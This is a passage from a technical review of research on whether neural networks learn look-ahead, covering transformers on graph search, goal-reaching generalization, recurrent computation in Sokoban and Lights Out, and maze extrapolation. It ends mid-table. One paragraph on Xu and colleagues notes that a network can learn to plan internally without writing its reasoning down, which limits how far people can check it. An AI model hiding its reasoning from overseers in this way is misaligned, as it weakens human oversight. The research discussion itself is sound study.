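None of these three studies tested the trained players for look-ahead. The no-op experiment comes closer, because it changed the reward and counted how often networks took extra time, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not report probing the plans of the retrained networks. They also added an action to the game, although the runs in which a no-op carried the same penalty as a move serve as a control for this change. A fuller test would train the same network on the same Boxoban levels with and without the box bonus, then compare the planning effect and the accuracy of the box probe. The networks compared would have to solve similar shares of levels, because a network trained on sparse reward might show little look-ahead only because it had learned less.

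## Graph search: setting the number of steps to look ahead

Nobody has measured how much look-ahead a medium Boxoban level requires. In graph puzzles, the experimenter can build each graph around a chosen look-ahead depth. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues trained the same small network on three kinds of graph, which differed in how often the network needed deep look-ahead and how well a shortcut could replace it.

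Each network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Its input was a list of symbols giving the graph's arrows, the start and the goal. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the list copy information from other positions. Language models usually allow copying only from earlier positions, which is awkward when the arrows are in random order, so the researchers dropped this restriction. The networks had six layers and accepted 128 symbols, enough for graphs of up to 41 vertices. Each trained on 883 million graphs.

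### Why random graphs are shallow

The naive generator, the simplest of the three, arranges the vertices in a line. It gives each vertex between one and four incoming arrows from randomly chosen earlier vertices, and with probability 5/8 it gives just one. It then picks a start and a goal at random and discards the graph if no path connects them. Most of these graphs need only one or two steps of look-ahead, and in a sample of ten million almost none needed more than six.

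Long chains are rare because a random arrow tends to skip many vertices. On average, an arrow into a vertex comes from about halfway back along the line, so a path traced back from the 41st vertex passes near the 20th, the 10th and the 5th. If every vertex had a single incoming arrow, the last of 41 vertices would be only about 4.3 steps from the first on average. The path to the goal and the longest rival path must also both be long in the same graph.

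A network trained on these graphs can do well with a rule such as "choose a neighbour that has an arrow to the goal, or failing that, one with outgoing arrows". Saparov and colleagues did not check whether their network used this rule, but its scores are consistent with a rule like it. The network was inaccurate on graphs that needed more look-ahead, even at depths seen in training, such as five.

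### Removing the shortcuts

For a chosen look-ahead L, the balanced generator builds a chain of L arrows from the start to the goal, then adds rival chains from the start, each L or L + 1 arrows long. No rival is shorter than the correct chain, so a network can't reject one for ending early. Rivals are slightly longer on average, but a network would have to follow them to their ends to use this difference, which is itself look-ahead.

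A graph made only of such chains would have a recognisable shape, because the start would be the only vertex without an incoming arrow and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and further vertices with up to three arrows in each direction. These attach preferentially to vertices that already have many arrows, so a few vertices become hubs. Finally, the generator shuffles the labels. Because it draws L evenly from the range up to 20, the network receives roughly 44 million examples at each depth.

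Star graphs are simpler. They consist of several chains of equal length radiating from the start, with the goal at the end of one. Saparov and colleagues varied the number and length of the chains evenly, but left the recognisable shape alone. They tested every network on new graphs of all three kinds:

| Training graphs | Look-ahead in training | Result on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Mostly 1 or 2 | Low accuracy on deeper graphs |
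| Star | Evenly spread | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | Evenly spread | Close to perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | Evenly spread | Also succeeds at 13 and 14, but not beyond |

The first three rows vary the training graphs. The last row tests extrapolation, which the network managed for only two extra steps.

Training went much the same way when the researchers wrote the graphs as proofs in English sentences.

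### How the network looks ahead

To find out what the network had learned from balanced training, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes lowered the score of its answer. They then altered the vertices and positions in the input to see what information each important copying step relied on. For each of 2,000 graphs, 100 at each depth, they linked these steps into a diagram of how information travelled from the input to the answer.

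In almost all cases the diagrams matched a procedure called path merging. Each vertex stores the set of vertices it can reach, and in each layer it adds the set stored at a vertex on the edge of its current set. For example, a graph could have two chains from the start S: S → A → B → C → G, where G is the goal, and S → P → Q → R → T.

| Distance covered | S can reach | A can reach | P can reach |
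|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | A, P | B | Q |
| 2 steps | A, B, P, Q | B, C | Q, R |
| 4 steps | All eight other vertices | B, C, G | Q, R, T |

In the first round, each vertex records its direct neighbours. In the second, A adds the set stored at B, which contains C. In the third, A adds the set stored at C, which contains G. A's set now contains the goal and P's does not, so the correct first step is to A.

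The distance doubles each round because each vertex merges two sets that have both been growing. If each layer does one round, six layers can cover 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 steps, and none of the training graphs needed as many as 32.

The same procedure works backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. In the example, G would first store C, then B and C, then S, A, B and C. Of the start's two neighbours, only A is in that set. The network trained on depths up to 20 seems to have worked this way. On 100 graphs with a look-ahead of nine, each vertex on the path received information mostly from the vertex one step closer to the start in the first two layers, two steps closer in the third and four steps closer in the fourth. The network trained on depths up to 12 showed a less regular mixture of both directions. The researchers suspect that the direction depends on the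 random starting weights.

Many merges were smaller than they could have been, which helps explain why extrapolation stopped so soon. For example, a network that covered 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 14 steps after each of its six layers in turn (invented figures) would solve every training graph with L up to 12 but fail when L was 15 or more. Training would not push it to merge larger sets. The limited extrapolation is therefore compatible with a general procedure that the network applies only as far as training required.

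Path merging is a form of look-ahead, but it is not search in the strict sense because the network does not compare complete plans. The diagrams can't rule out other methods, since the analysis discarded copying steps that did not fit the procedure. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some graphs.

### Larger graphs

As the graphs grew, fewer of the 14 networks trained at each size learned the balanced task. Each network had eight layers and trained on 236 million graphs. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and trained networks of widely varying sizes. The larger networks more quickly reached the stage where progress stalls, but the amount of training needed to get past it had no clear relation to network size.

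Search depth may have increased along with graph size. A balanced graph of 41 vertices can have a look-ahead of up to 20, compared with 10 for a graph of 21 vertices. If the training depths ran up to the maximum for each size, as they did in the first experiment, the larger graphs were harder both because they had more vertices and because they required a longer look-ahead.

A network that writes out intermediate steps should not need many layers. In a depth-first search, the solver follows one route until it is stuck, then returns to the last vertex with an unvisited neighbour. Any unvisited neighbour is an acceptable next step, so the solver doesn't need to look ahead. Saparov and colleagues gave networks the graph and the vertices visited so far, and trained them to name the next one. Networks with three layers learned this at every size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew.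 Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so they did not reduce the total computation.

A second version split each step in two. The network first chose a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour, then named that neighbour. Networks did the first part well, but on large graphs they did badly on the second, which only requires finding one suitable arrow in a list. Part of the difficulty with large graphs therefore seems to have little to do with looking ahead.

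Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give more encouraging theoretical results in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They prove that a two-layer transformer can perform an exact depth-first search on N vertices with a size (attention heads times width times numerical precision) that grows roughly as N log N. On dense graphs, a single layer would need a size proportional to N² even just to identify the vertex that an arrow leads to. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn the search by gradient-based training and apply it to unseen graphs. This second result assumes carefully selected training data that treat all vertex labels alike, so it is compatible with the trouble Saparov and colleagues had in practice.

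### A single choice that depends on a distant goal

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied a smaller task on star graphs, which they call path-star graphs. The network reads the shuffled arrows, the start and the goal, and has to write out the whole path, which is S, A, B, C, G in the example above.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used the standard training method for language models, in which the network predicts each symbol given the correct earlier symbols. Once it has A, it can find B by following the only arrow that leaves A, and it can find C and G the same way. Only the choice of A depends on the goal. They call this way of following arrows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

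They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs for each shape: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose the right chain about as often as a random guess would, which is 50% of the time for two chains and 20% for five. When the researchers inserted a wrong first vertex, the networks almost always followed the wrong chain to its end.

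Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the easy predictions use up most of the training signal. The remaining feedback, on the first vertex, gives no credit for a partly correct method. If the network has to combine five operations, with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. If a single wrong operation spoils the answer, only the fully correct combination scores above chance.

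Training the network to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, largely solved the problem. This shows that the networks could learn to follow the arrows, but it removes the need to look ahead, because each step becomes a simple look-up. A second remedy replaced the correct earlier symbols with blanks, so that the network had to work out the whole path from the graph. Most networks trained this way could not even fit the training data, but they succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the vertices nearest the goal first and worked backwards.

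### Replications and remedies

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two million graphs and eleven training runs per setting, and no run succeeded. Training also failed when the network only had to predict the first vertex, which leaves no easy predictions to use as a shortcut. The shortcut alone therefore can't explain why that vertex is hard to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the shortcut removes feedback that might otherwise have helped.

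Frydenlund found other causes. With 100 possible labels, even a star with two chains of four arrows can appear in about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ forms. Two million examples cover so few of these that they can contain accidental patterns, and the networks overfitted. Showing the same graph with different goals reduced the overfitting. Frydenlund also removed the restriction that a position can copy only from earlier positions. Under that restriction, a network needs different rules depending on whether a connecting arrow comes before or after the current one. With both changes and a larger network, 91% to 100% of runs succeeded, depending on the number of chains.

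The restriction makes learning harder, but networks can learn despite it. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers under it, generating new graphs throughout training. Ordinary training still failed on graphs of nine vertices, but several modest changes made the task learnable. One was to hide or replace some of the correct earlier vertices during training. If the network has to predict C without seeing B, it can trace the path back from the goal, as it must to find the first vertex, but over fewer steps. Another was to train the network to rank all the remaining vertices on the path above the rest of the graph. Frydenlund concludes that networks fail to learn the unmodified task because it has no such smaller steps to learn from. These methods worked less well as the chains became longer or more numerous.

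Two other papers test changes to what the network learns to predict. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a network solves star graphs reliably when it learns to predict symbols from varied parts of the sequence instead of always from the preceding ones. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks trained to predict several symbols ahead did better than those trained to predict only the next one, and the difference was clear with enough data.

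The 2026 study also replaced the star with a binary tree, in which every intermediate vertex has two outgoing arrows. The previous vertex no longer determines the next one, so the shortcut stops working. Ordinary next-symbol training then began to produce planning, although predicting several symbols still worked better. Removing the shortcut helped, but the tree also added easier decisions. In a tree four levels deep, the first choice depends on a goal four steps away and the last on a goal one step away, so a single path contains training examples at several depths.

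### How many steps networks discover for themselves

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed those easier examples by training each network on star graphs of one fixed depth and asking only for the first vertex. All chains had the same length, so the network could not beat chance without tracing a path. They excluded a depth of two because the answer there is the vertex with an arrow to the goal. They tested five different numbers of chains, and counted a network as planning at a given depth if it scored detectably above chance, even by a small margin, with at least one of them.

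| Network | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million weights | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt but no training | 7 |

The last four are pretrained language models. The researchers turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it had to answer immediately. They could not fine-tune it, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others.

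The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought it to chance level. It then either learned the full method and reached perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs. At a depth of four it never learned the method, even with more layers, width or attention heads. The pretrained models also failed on a graph with only 13 vertices and a depth of six, though they easily solved larger, shallower graphs, so depth was an obstacle separate from graph size in this experiment.

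Language models trained at six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, but models trained at up to five steps extrapolated to tests as deep as eight. They could therefore carry out searches that they could not learn directly. When these models erred on deeper graphs, they often chose a vertex on the correct path. Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 95% of its errors, which suggests that it traced the path back from the goal and stopped too soon.

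When Xu and colleagues taught the models to write out the backward path, they solved graphs twenty steps deep after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training. It ended up solving graphs with two chains at a depth of six without writing anything, twice the depth it had discovered unaided. Its eight layers were evidently enough for more than three steps. Ma and Sojoudi's construction points the same way, although it is for a network that writes out its search. It gives a network of k layers, for k of three or more, a look-ahead of

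1 + 2^(k−3)

which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. This is a depth that a suitable set of weights can achieve, and it leaves open whether training will find those weights.

Xu and colleagues conclude that if language models can't discover long plans internally, they may have to write their reasoning down, which would help safety because people could check it. But the experiment that gradually removed the written steps limits this benefit, because it showed that a network can learn a method by writing out the steps and later use it without writing them.

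### Depth or shortcuts

Balanced graphs require deep look-ahead far more often than naive graphs and have fewer regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so comparing only these two types of graph can't show which difference mattered.

The star-trained network had trained on an even spread of depths, yet it did worse on naive graphs, most of which need only one or two steps, than on balanced ones. Too little training at depth can't explain this. A more likely cause is that the network relied on the shape of a star, in which every vertex except the start has exactly one incoming arrow. In naive graphs, about three vertices in eight have more than one. Balanced graphs, like stars, are built around chains leading from the start, so they are closer to the graphs it was trained on.

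The simpler explanation for the naive-trained network's low scores on deep graphs is that it saw few deep examples, but its training also rewarded short-sighted rules. A further experiment could separate these causes by training a network on graphs from the balanced generator, with L almost always one or two. That network would have little practice at depth and few regularities in graph shape to exploit. If it still extrapolated poorly, the shortage of deep examples would be the main cause.

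An even spread of depths also gives a network easy graphs from which it can build up to harder ones. Xu and colleagues think this explains why Saparov and colleagues got so much further. Path merging needs only one more round at depth eight than at depth four, so a network that has learned the shallower case already has most of what it needs for the deeper one. But the two studies also differ in their restrictions on attention, the number of examples and the shape of the graphs, so the comparison is not controlled. Frydenlund's results support the same explanation, since most of the changes that worked gave the network smaller versions of the problem. A training set can therefore have too many shallow graphs, as the naive one does, or too few, as the fixed-depth stars do.

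Deep examples can also do harm if they exceed what the network can compute, as Ye and colleagues found for graph connectivity. The balanced graphs stayed within that limit, because path merging over six layers can cover 32 steps and the deepest graph needed 20. But limited capacity can't fully explain why networks learn heuristics. Ye and colleagues' first transformers, trained on random graphs of 20 vertices, still failed on unfamiliar shapes when they had more layers. By the 3^L rule, three layers can cover 27 steps, more than any path in a graph that size requires. A network with enough layers to compute the exact answer may still learn a heuristic if it works well on the training graphs.

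## Training on nearby goals and testing on distant ones

A network trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads of up to 12 steps worked only up to 14 steps. Goal-reaching tasks allow a similar test for solution length. Because the network receives a goal along with the current state, an experimenter can train it on goals a few moves away and then test it on much more distant goals in the same environment.

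### Why success nearby might carry over

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when training on near goals should be enough for distant ones. Their answer depends on a property they call planning invariance, which means that a policy makes the same move when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a waypoint on the best route to that goal.

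Suppose a policy makes the same move for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route to it. Suppose also that it makes the best move for every goal up to ten moves away, wherever it starts. The best route to a goal 20 moves away passes through a waypoint ten moves away, so the policy makes the correct move for that goal too. The same argument extends to 40 moves, 80 moves and so on.

Myers and colleagues get this property from the way the policy measures distance. If d(s, g) is the distance from state s to goal g, the triangle inequality requires that

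d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct distance. A distance that obeys this rule but may differ between the two directions is called a quasimetric. Puzzles need the second feature, because some Sokoban pushes are irreversible. Some neural networks have a quasimetric built into their design and obey the inequality whatever their weights.

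The guarantee holds only if the policy already succeeds on every nearby goal from every possible start, including the states it would pass through on the way to a distant goal. Myers and colleagues also define the policy using the true distance, whereas a network has to learn one, and the triangle inequality alone does not determine what it learns. For example, a distance that is correct up to ten moves and equals ten for everything further away obeys the inequality, but a policy using it would rank all moves equally when the goal is 30 moves away.

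In practice, success fades with distance. Myers and colleagues measure how fast with a number η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. They add up the success rate over all distances, counting the range where the policy always succeeds as 1. In the worst case the total is

1 + η / (1 − 2η)

when η is below 0.5, and it is unlimited otherwise. The total is 1.125 when η is 0.1 and 3 when η is 0.4. An unlimited total is less impressive than it sounds, because after five doublings a policy with η at 0.5 reaches about 3% of its goals, and one with η at 0.8 reaches about 33%.

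One experiment estimated η on a simple navigation task. All the networks were trained on short trips, but they differed in their training objective and in how they represented distance. The best quasimetric method had an η of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for networks that used the straight-line distance between learned representations. A policy that moved at random was perfectly planning-invariant, since it ignored the goal, but it generalized poorly because it did not reliably reach even nearby goals.

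Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most ten metres away and tested it on goals further off. Both the learning method and the network's design affected how well success carried over to the longer distances, and no method generalized perfectly. On open ground, a goal 50 metres away is in the same direction as a point ten metres along the same line, so a robot can extrapolate by walking towards the goal. A maze with an S-shaped corridor is a better test because the direct line runs into walls. The quasimetric network kept more of its success than a standard one in that maze too.

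### Combining familiar pieces

A puzzle with boxes makes it harder to cover every nearby situation in training. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, built a version of Sokoban without walls in which the player picks boxes up and puts them down. Nothing the player does is irreversible, so there are no deadlocks. They trained and tested networks in two main settings:

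| Setting | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters | Move all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter | Move them to the diagonally opposite quarter |
| Few-to-Many | Some boxes start on targets, and the player moves the rest | No box starts on a target |

In Quarters, a network could solve the test by joining two familiar tasks, each a move to an adjacent quarter, which researchers call stitching. Training includes every start and every goal, but never the combinations used in the test. With several boxes, the network can also reach unfamiliar states. If it leaves two boxes in the middle quarter and carries a third to the final one, it creates an arrangement that training between adjacent quarters would not produce.

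Bortkiewicz and colleagues varied the learning method, the size of the network that estimates returns, and whether that network was a quasimetric. They compared temporal-difference learning, the one-step method that Park and colleagues tried on the combination lock, with Monte Carlo learning, whose training target is the return that actually followed. The usual view is that only temporal-difference learning can stitch, because it passes value estimates from one recorded attempt to another.

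Temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning could both stitch, meaning they combined what they learned on nearby goals to reach distant ones. Temporal-difference learning did slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. In Few-to-Many, performance often dropped about as little between training and test for the Monte Carlo networks as for the temporal-difference ones. In Quarters, performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew, and even temporal-difference learning could fail.

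Neither setting requires much look-ahead. The player can fetch any misplaced box, carry it to any free target and repeat until the level is solved. On a 6×6 board, each box takes at most 22 actions (ten to reach it, one to lift it, ten to carry it and one to put it down), so four boxes take at most 88, assuming that the player can walk over squares that hold boxes. A network that follows this rule would pass every test within a limit of 100 actions, so passing does not show that a network plans. A network that fails did not learn a rule this general in training.

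### Repeating a computation on the same state

Ghugare and colleagues used these box tasks, on a 6×6 board with a limit of 100 actions, to test whether a network that computes for longer does better on distant goals. They also used Lights Out, in which the network had to turn one pattern of lights into another. They trained it on patterns that needed few presses and tested it on patterns that needed more.

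Their recurrent network applies one small block several times to the same state before each move. If c is the block's memory, each repeat changes it to

c′ = f·c + (1 − f)·I

where I is a newly computed value and f is the same kind of gate as in the DRC. The repeats share one set of weights, so adding repeats increases the computation without adding parameters. Unlike the DRC, the network starts from an empty memory at every move. Ghugare and colleagues chose the number of repeats before training, so their comparisons are between separately trained networks, whereas thinking steps are extra time for a finished one.

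They compared it with a feedforward network, which has a few layers and about the same number of weights, and with a ResNet, which is deeper. On the box tasks the recurrent network had about 500,000 weights and the ResNet about three million. These are their average success rates over five training runs, measured on the training tasks:

| Training task | Recurrent, 10 repeats | ResNet | Feedforward |
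|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes to an adjacent quarter | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Four boxes to an adjacent quarter | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The recurrent network learned Lights Out far better than the others. On the Quarters tasks, the ResNet learned more slowly but caught up by the end. After a tenth of the training with four boxes, it solved 46% of levels, while the recurrent network solved 88%.

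Ghugare and colleagues report the results on longer test tasks as learning curves. The recurrent network beat the feedforward one on every task and the ResNet on most of them (four of six according to the text, four of five according to a caption). The gap was widest on 4×4 Lights Out, where the other networks solved almost no puzzles.

How much this reveals about extrapolation depends on the training scores, because a network that solves 0.3% of its training puzzles will fail longer ones too, whatever method it was learning. The best comparison is therefore Quarters with three or four boxes. The recurrent network and the ResNet finished training there with almost equal scores, so a difference on the diagonal test would have to come from how they solved the training tasks. In the study by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, the standard networks had scored zero on the four-box version of that test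 with several learning methods.

Success on longer Lights Out puzzles doesn't imply look-ahead either, since the puzzle's algebra handles distant patterns as easily as near ones. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that repetition suits Lights Out because its solution applies the same computation again and again, but that description could fit the algebra as well as a search.

The amount of computation can't explain all of these results, because the ResNet used about twice as much as the recurrent network with ten repeats and usually did worse. More repeats helped the recurrent network, with performance often peaking at five in the box and Lights Out tasks. But repeating a block without the gate f did not bring the same benefit. An LSTM block, which has its own gates, did slightly better than the researchers' gated block. Extra computation seems to help only when the network can keep and revise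 intermediate results.

### The long-horizon theorem

Ghugare and colleagues also prove that some tasks require more computation as the horizon grows. They treat a policy as a program for a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, and count the steps it takes to choose one action. The limit on steps depends on the length n of the text describing the state. For example, fast policies might be allowed n² steps and slow ones n³. The theorem holds for any two limits that are far enough apart.

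For any such pair, they construct a task on which a slow policy is perfect. The best fast policy matches it on every training task and still fails on infinitely many longer ones. The construction works as follows:

1. Each state contains the text of some program, followed by a marker and a row of zeros.
2. The correct action is the opposite of the answer that this program would itself give on this state, as long as the program finishes within a set time. If it does not finish, a fixed answer is correct.
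3. A correct action removes one zero. A wrong one ends the attempt with no reward. The policy earns its reward when all the zeros are gone, so more zeros mean a longer horizon.
4. Training uses only states up to a fixed length. There are finitely many of these, so a fast policy can store all the correct actions in a table.

A fast policy is also a program, so some states contain its own text. When the row of zeros in such a state is long enough, the policy finishes within the time limit, and the correct action is by definition the opposite of the one it takes, so it fails at the first move. Every sufficiently large number of zeros gives such a state, so the policy fails on infinitely many. A slow policy avoids these failures because it has time to simulate the fast program and give the opposite answer.

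This establishes that perfect training scores can hide a lack of computation that no further training on the same tasks would reveal. The theorem gives much less information about trained networks:

- **The failures are made to measure.** Each fast policy fails on states that contain its own program. Nothing follows about whether a given network fails on longer Sokoban levels or Lights Out patterns.
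- **More computation is necessary, not sufficient.** The slow policies could also store the training answers in a table and fail on everything longer. The theorem does not predict which solution training would find.
- **The inputs grow with the horizon.** On a fixed 6×6 board the input always has the same size and the number of states is finite, so a large enough table could cover every task, however long its solution.

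The construction also requires no look-ahead. The current state alone determines the correct action, and a mistake ends the attempt at once. A longer horizon is harder here only because the row of zeros is longer, which makes each question harder to answer. In this respect it resembles the combination lock.

### Learning from another network's data

A network that computes for longer might do better because it learns more from the same experience, or because it plays better during training and so collects better experience. Ghugare and colleagues separated these two explanations by training two networks together on two of the four-box tasks. The active network played as usual. The passive network had the same design but its own weights, and learned only from the active network's recorded play.

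Performance improved most when the passive network used five repeats, even if the active network used only one. The active network scored poorly, but its records contained almost everything the passive network needed to score well. Both networks learned from the same experience, so the difference in their scores must come from what they could compute.

In the reverse arrangement, a passive network with one repeat learned from the data of an active network with five. It did worse than a one-repeat network that learned from its own play. One repeat may be too few to represent a good policy, however good the data. Or the passive network may have done worse because networks often learn poorly from data they did not collect, since they cannot test their own mistaken choices. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

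When the active network used more repeats, the passive network scored only marginally higher on the training tasks and slightly lower on the longer test tasks. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps mostly by increasing what the network can express, and little by improving exploration.

That conclusion may depend on how easily a player can finish the tasks by accident. When a player can undo every move and may have only one box to place, even a weak network will often succeed by chance, so its records will contain useful successes. In Boxoban, a weak player soon gets a box stuck in a corner, and its records of hard levels would contain few solutions. Exploration can also matter in the reversible box tasks. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the poor results of one simple Monte Carlo method to inefficient exploration.

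### How much computation a distant goal needs

The recurrent network of Ghugare and colleagues does the same amount of computation at every move, though some moves are presumably harder than others. To find out where computation matters most, they estimated how much a five-repeat network would lose by playing hastily for a while. Let V₅(s) be the return the five-repeat network expects from state s. Suppose a one-repeat network then chooses the next n moves, earning rewards r₁ to r_n and ending in state s_n. The loss is

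V₅(s) − [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_n + γⁿV₅(s_n)]

On successful attempts at the four-box Quarters task, the loss increased with n and peaked in the first half of the attempt, then declined towards zero as the last boxes reached their targets. The pacing that Taufeeque and colleagues saw in Sokoban also happened mostly at the start of a level, when the network had the most left to work out.

In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) used a transformer policy that applies the same block repeatedly and stops when another loop would barely change its move probabilities, or after 16 loops. They trained it on unfiltered Boxoban levels for 100 million moves and compared the number of loops at each position with the fewest pushes still needed to solve the level.

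In levels the network went on to solve, the average number of loops rose from about six with one push remaining to more than ten with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes remaining. Training was the same throughout, so this is a comparison of test positions.

Eighteen more pushes took only about four more loops, so the network was not working out its solution one push per loop. Rusch and colleagues trained probes to read the pushes of an optimal solution from the network's activations. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% on the next push and from 30% to 45% on the fourth, but only from 27% to 30% on the sixteenth. These results suggest that the network used the extra time mainly to refine its next few pushes, and that it roughly represented the distant ones from the start.

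The number of remaining pushes is also an imperfect measure of required look-ahead. A position with 19 pushes to go usually has more boxes left to place, and so more possible pushes to choose from, than one with a single push left. The network may loop for longer because it has more alternatives, because the goal is further away, or both.

A network that keeps its memory between moves can spread the work over the whole solution. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban networks of different depths, with roughly the same amount of computation per move, for 50 million moves. Some carried their state from one move to the next and others began afresh each time. The scores below are for the largest networks on 1,000 unfiltered test levels:

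| Layers per move | State carried over | State reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A network without memory has to do all its sequential computation within one move, so it needs many layers, while a network with memory does best with two to four. Over a 30-move solution, a two-layer network with memory passes its state through 60 layers, so longer solutions give it more time to compute.

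Anokhin and colleagues observed this by using probes to read the player's planned route from the activations of networks with different depths, on the 906 test levels that all the networks solved. At the first move, the four-layer network had a more complete plan than the two-layer one. The two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. A one-layer network also narrowed the gap to an eight-layer one, but did not close it.

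Catching up in this way works only if the opening moves are easy. The network can finish its plan while the player walks several squares to the first box. If the player starts next to a box and faces an irreversible push, the network doesn't have that time unless it moves back and forth first. The selected levels probably favour the shallow network, since they exclude every level on which an unfinished plan led to a failure. For a network with memory, a level's difficulty therefore depends on how soon the first important decision comes, as well as how far ahead the network must look to make it.

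## Mazes and other algorithmic tasks: training on small instances, testing on large ones

A Sokoban network chooses one move at a time and receives the result, but other researchers train a network to take in a whole puzzle and output the full answer at once, such as the route through a maze. The training is supervised, so it involves no reward delay or exploration. The researchers train on small or easy instances, then freeze the weights and test on larger or harder ones, letting the network compute for longer. These experiments include some of the largest extrapolations in the field and one of the clearest examples of a network that extrapolates far without searching.

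### Running the same layers for longer

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, built a network in three parts. A first convolutional layer turns the puzzle into a map of numbers with the same layout. A block of four convolutional layers then computes a new map of the same shape, and the network repeats this block several times with the same weights. Three final layers turn the last map into an answer.

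One iteration is one run of the block, so a network with ten iterations has 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. Every iteration uses the same weights, so an experimenter can add iterations to a trained network as thinking steps. The comparison networks were feedforward networks of the same depth, in which every layer had its own weights and the depth could not change.

| Task | Training | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
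| Prefix sums | 10,000 strings of 32 bits | Strings of 40 and 44 bits |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes, 9×9 | 10,000 mazes, 13×13 |
| Chess puzzles | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 |

In prefix sums, the network has to output, for each position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far is odd. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 0, 1. According to the paper's description of its data, the longer strings have 44 and 48 bits. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel of the route is right. The chess ratings come from human players on the website Lichess, and the researchers accept that these ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

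When the networks ran for the same number of iterations in testing as in training, sharing weights helped only a little. At 48 layers, the recurrent networks solved 35% of the 40-bit strings and the feedforward ones 23%. Adding iterations at test time helped much more, and the recurrent networks then solved over 90% of the longer strings. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when tested with 20, and more than 70% with 25. The gains on chess were modest.

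Extra depth did not help feedforward networks in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with up to 528 layers. All of them fitted the training strings well, but the best solved 53% of the 40-bit strings and 27% of the 44-bit ones.

The outputs after each iteration suggest how the network used the extra time. On prefix sums, it settled the first bits early and the last bits only at the end. On mazes, the outputs contained several possible routes at first and later narrowed to one. In one example, the output became correct at the seventh iteration, but a few pixels became wrong again at the ninth.

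### Overthinking

A network that runs for far more iterations than it did in training often loses an answer it had already found, and its output may stop making sense altogether. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem overthinking, and makes one change to the network and another to its training to address it.

The original network reads the puzzle only once, before the first iteration. After that it works only from its own map, so it can't check errors in the map against the puzzle. With the change that Bansal and colleagues call recall, the network reads a fresh copy of the puzzle alongside its map at every iteration.

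The second change deals with a network that always trains with the same number of iterations, here 30. Such a network can learn behaviour that works only at a particular moment, like a step that belongs at iteration five. To discourage this, the researchers added a progressive loss to the training score:

1. Pick a random number n from 0 to 29 and run the network for n iterations, without learning from them.
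2. Pick another random number k, from 1 to 30 − n, and run k more iterations from the map that the first n produced.
3. Score the answer and adjust the weights according to those k iterations alone.

The network therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it starts from, without knowing how long it has been running. The full training score is

L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive

where L_full is the ordinary score after 30 iterations and α sets the balance. The best α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes.

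| Training | Test | No recall | Recall only | Recall and progressive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
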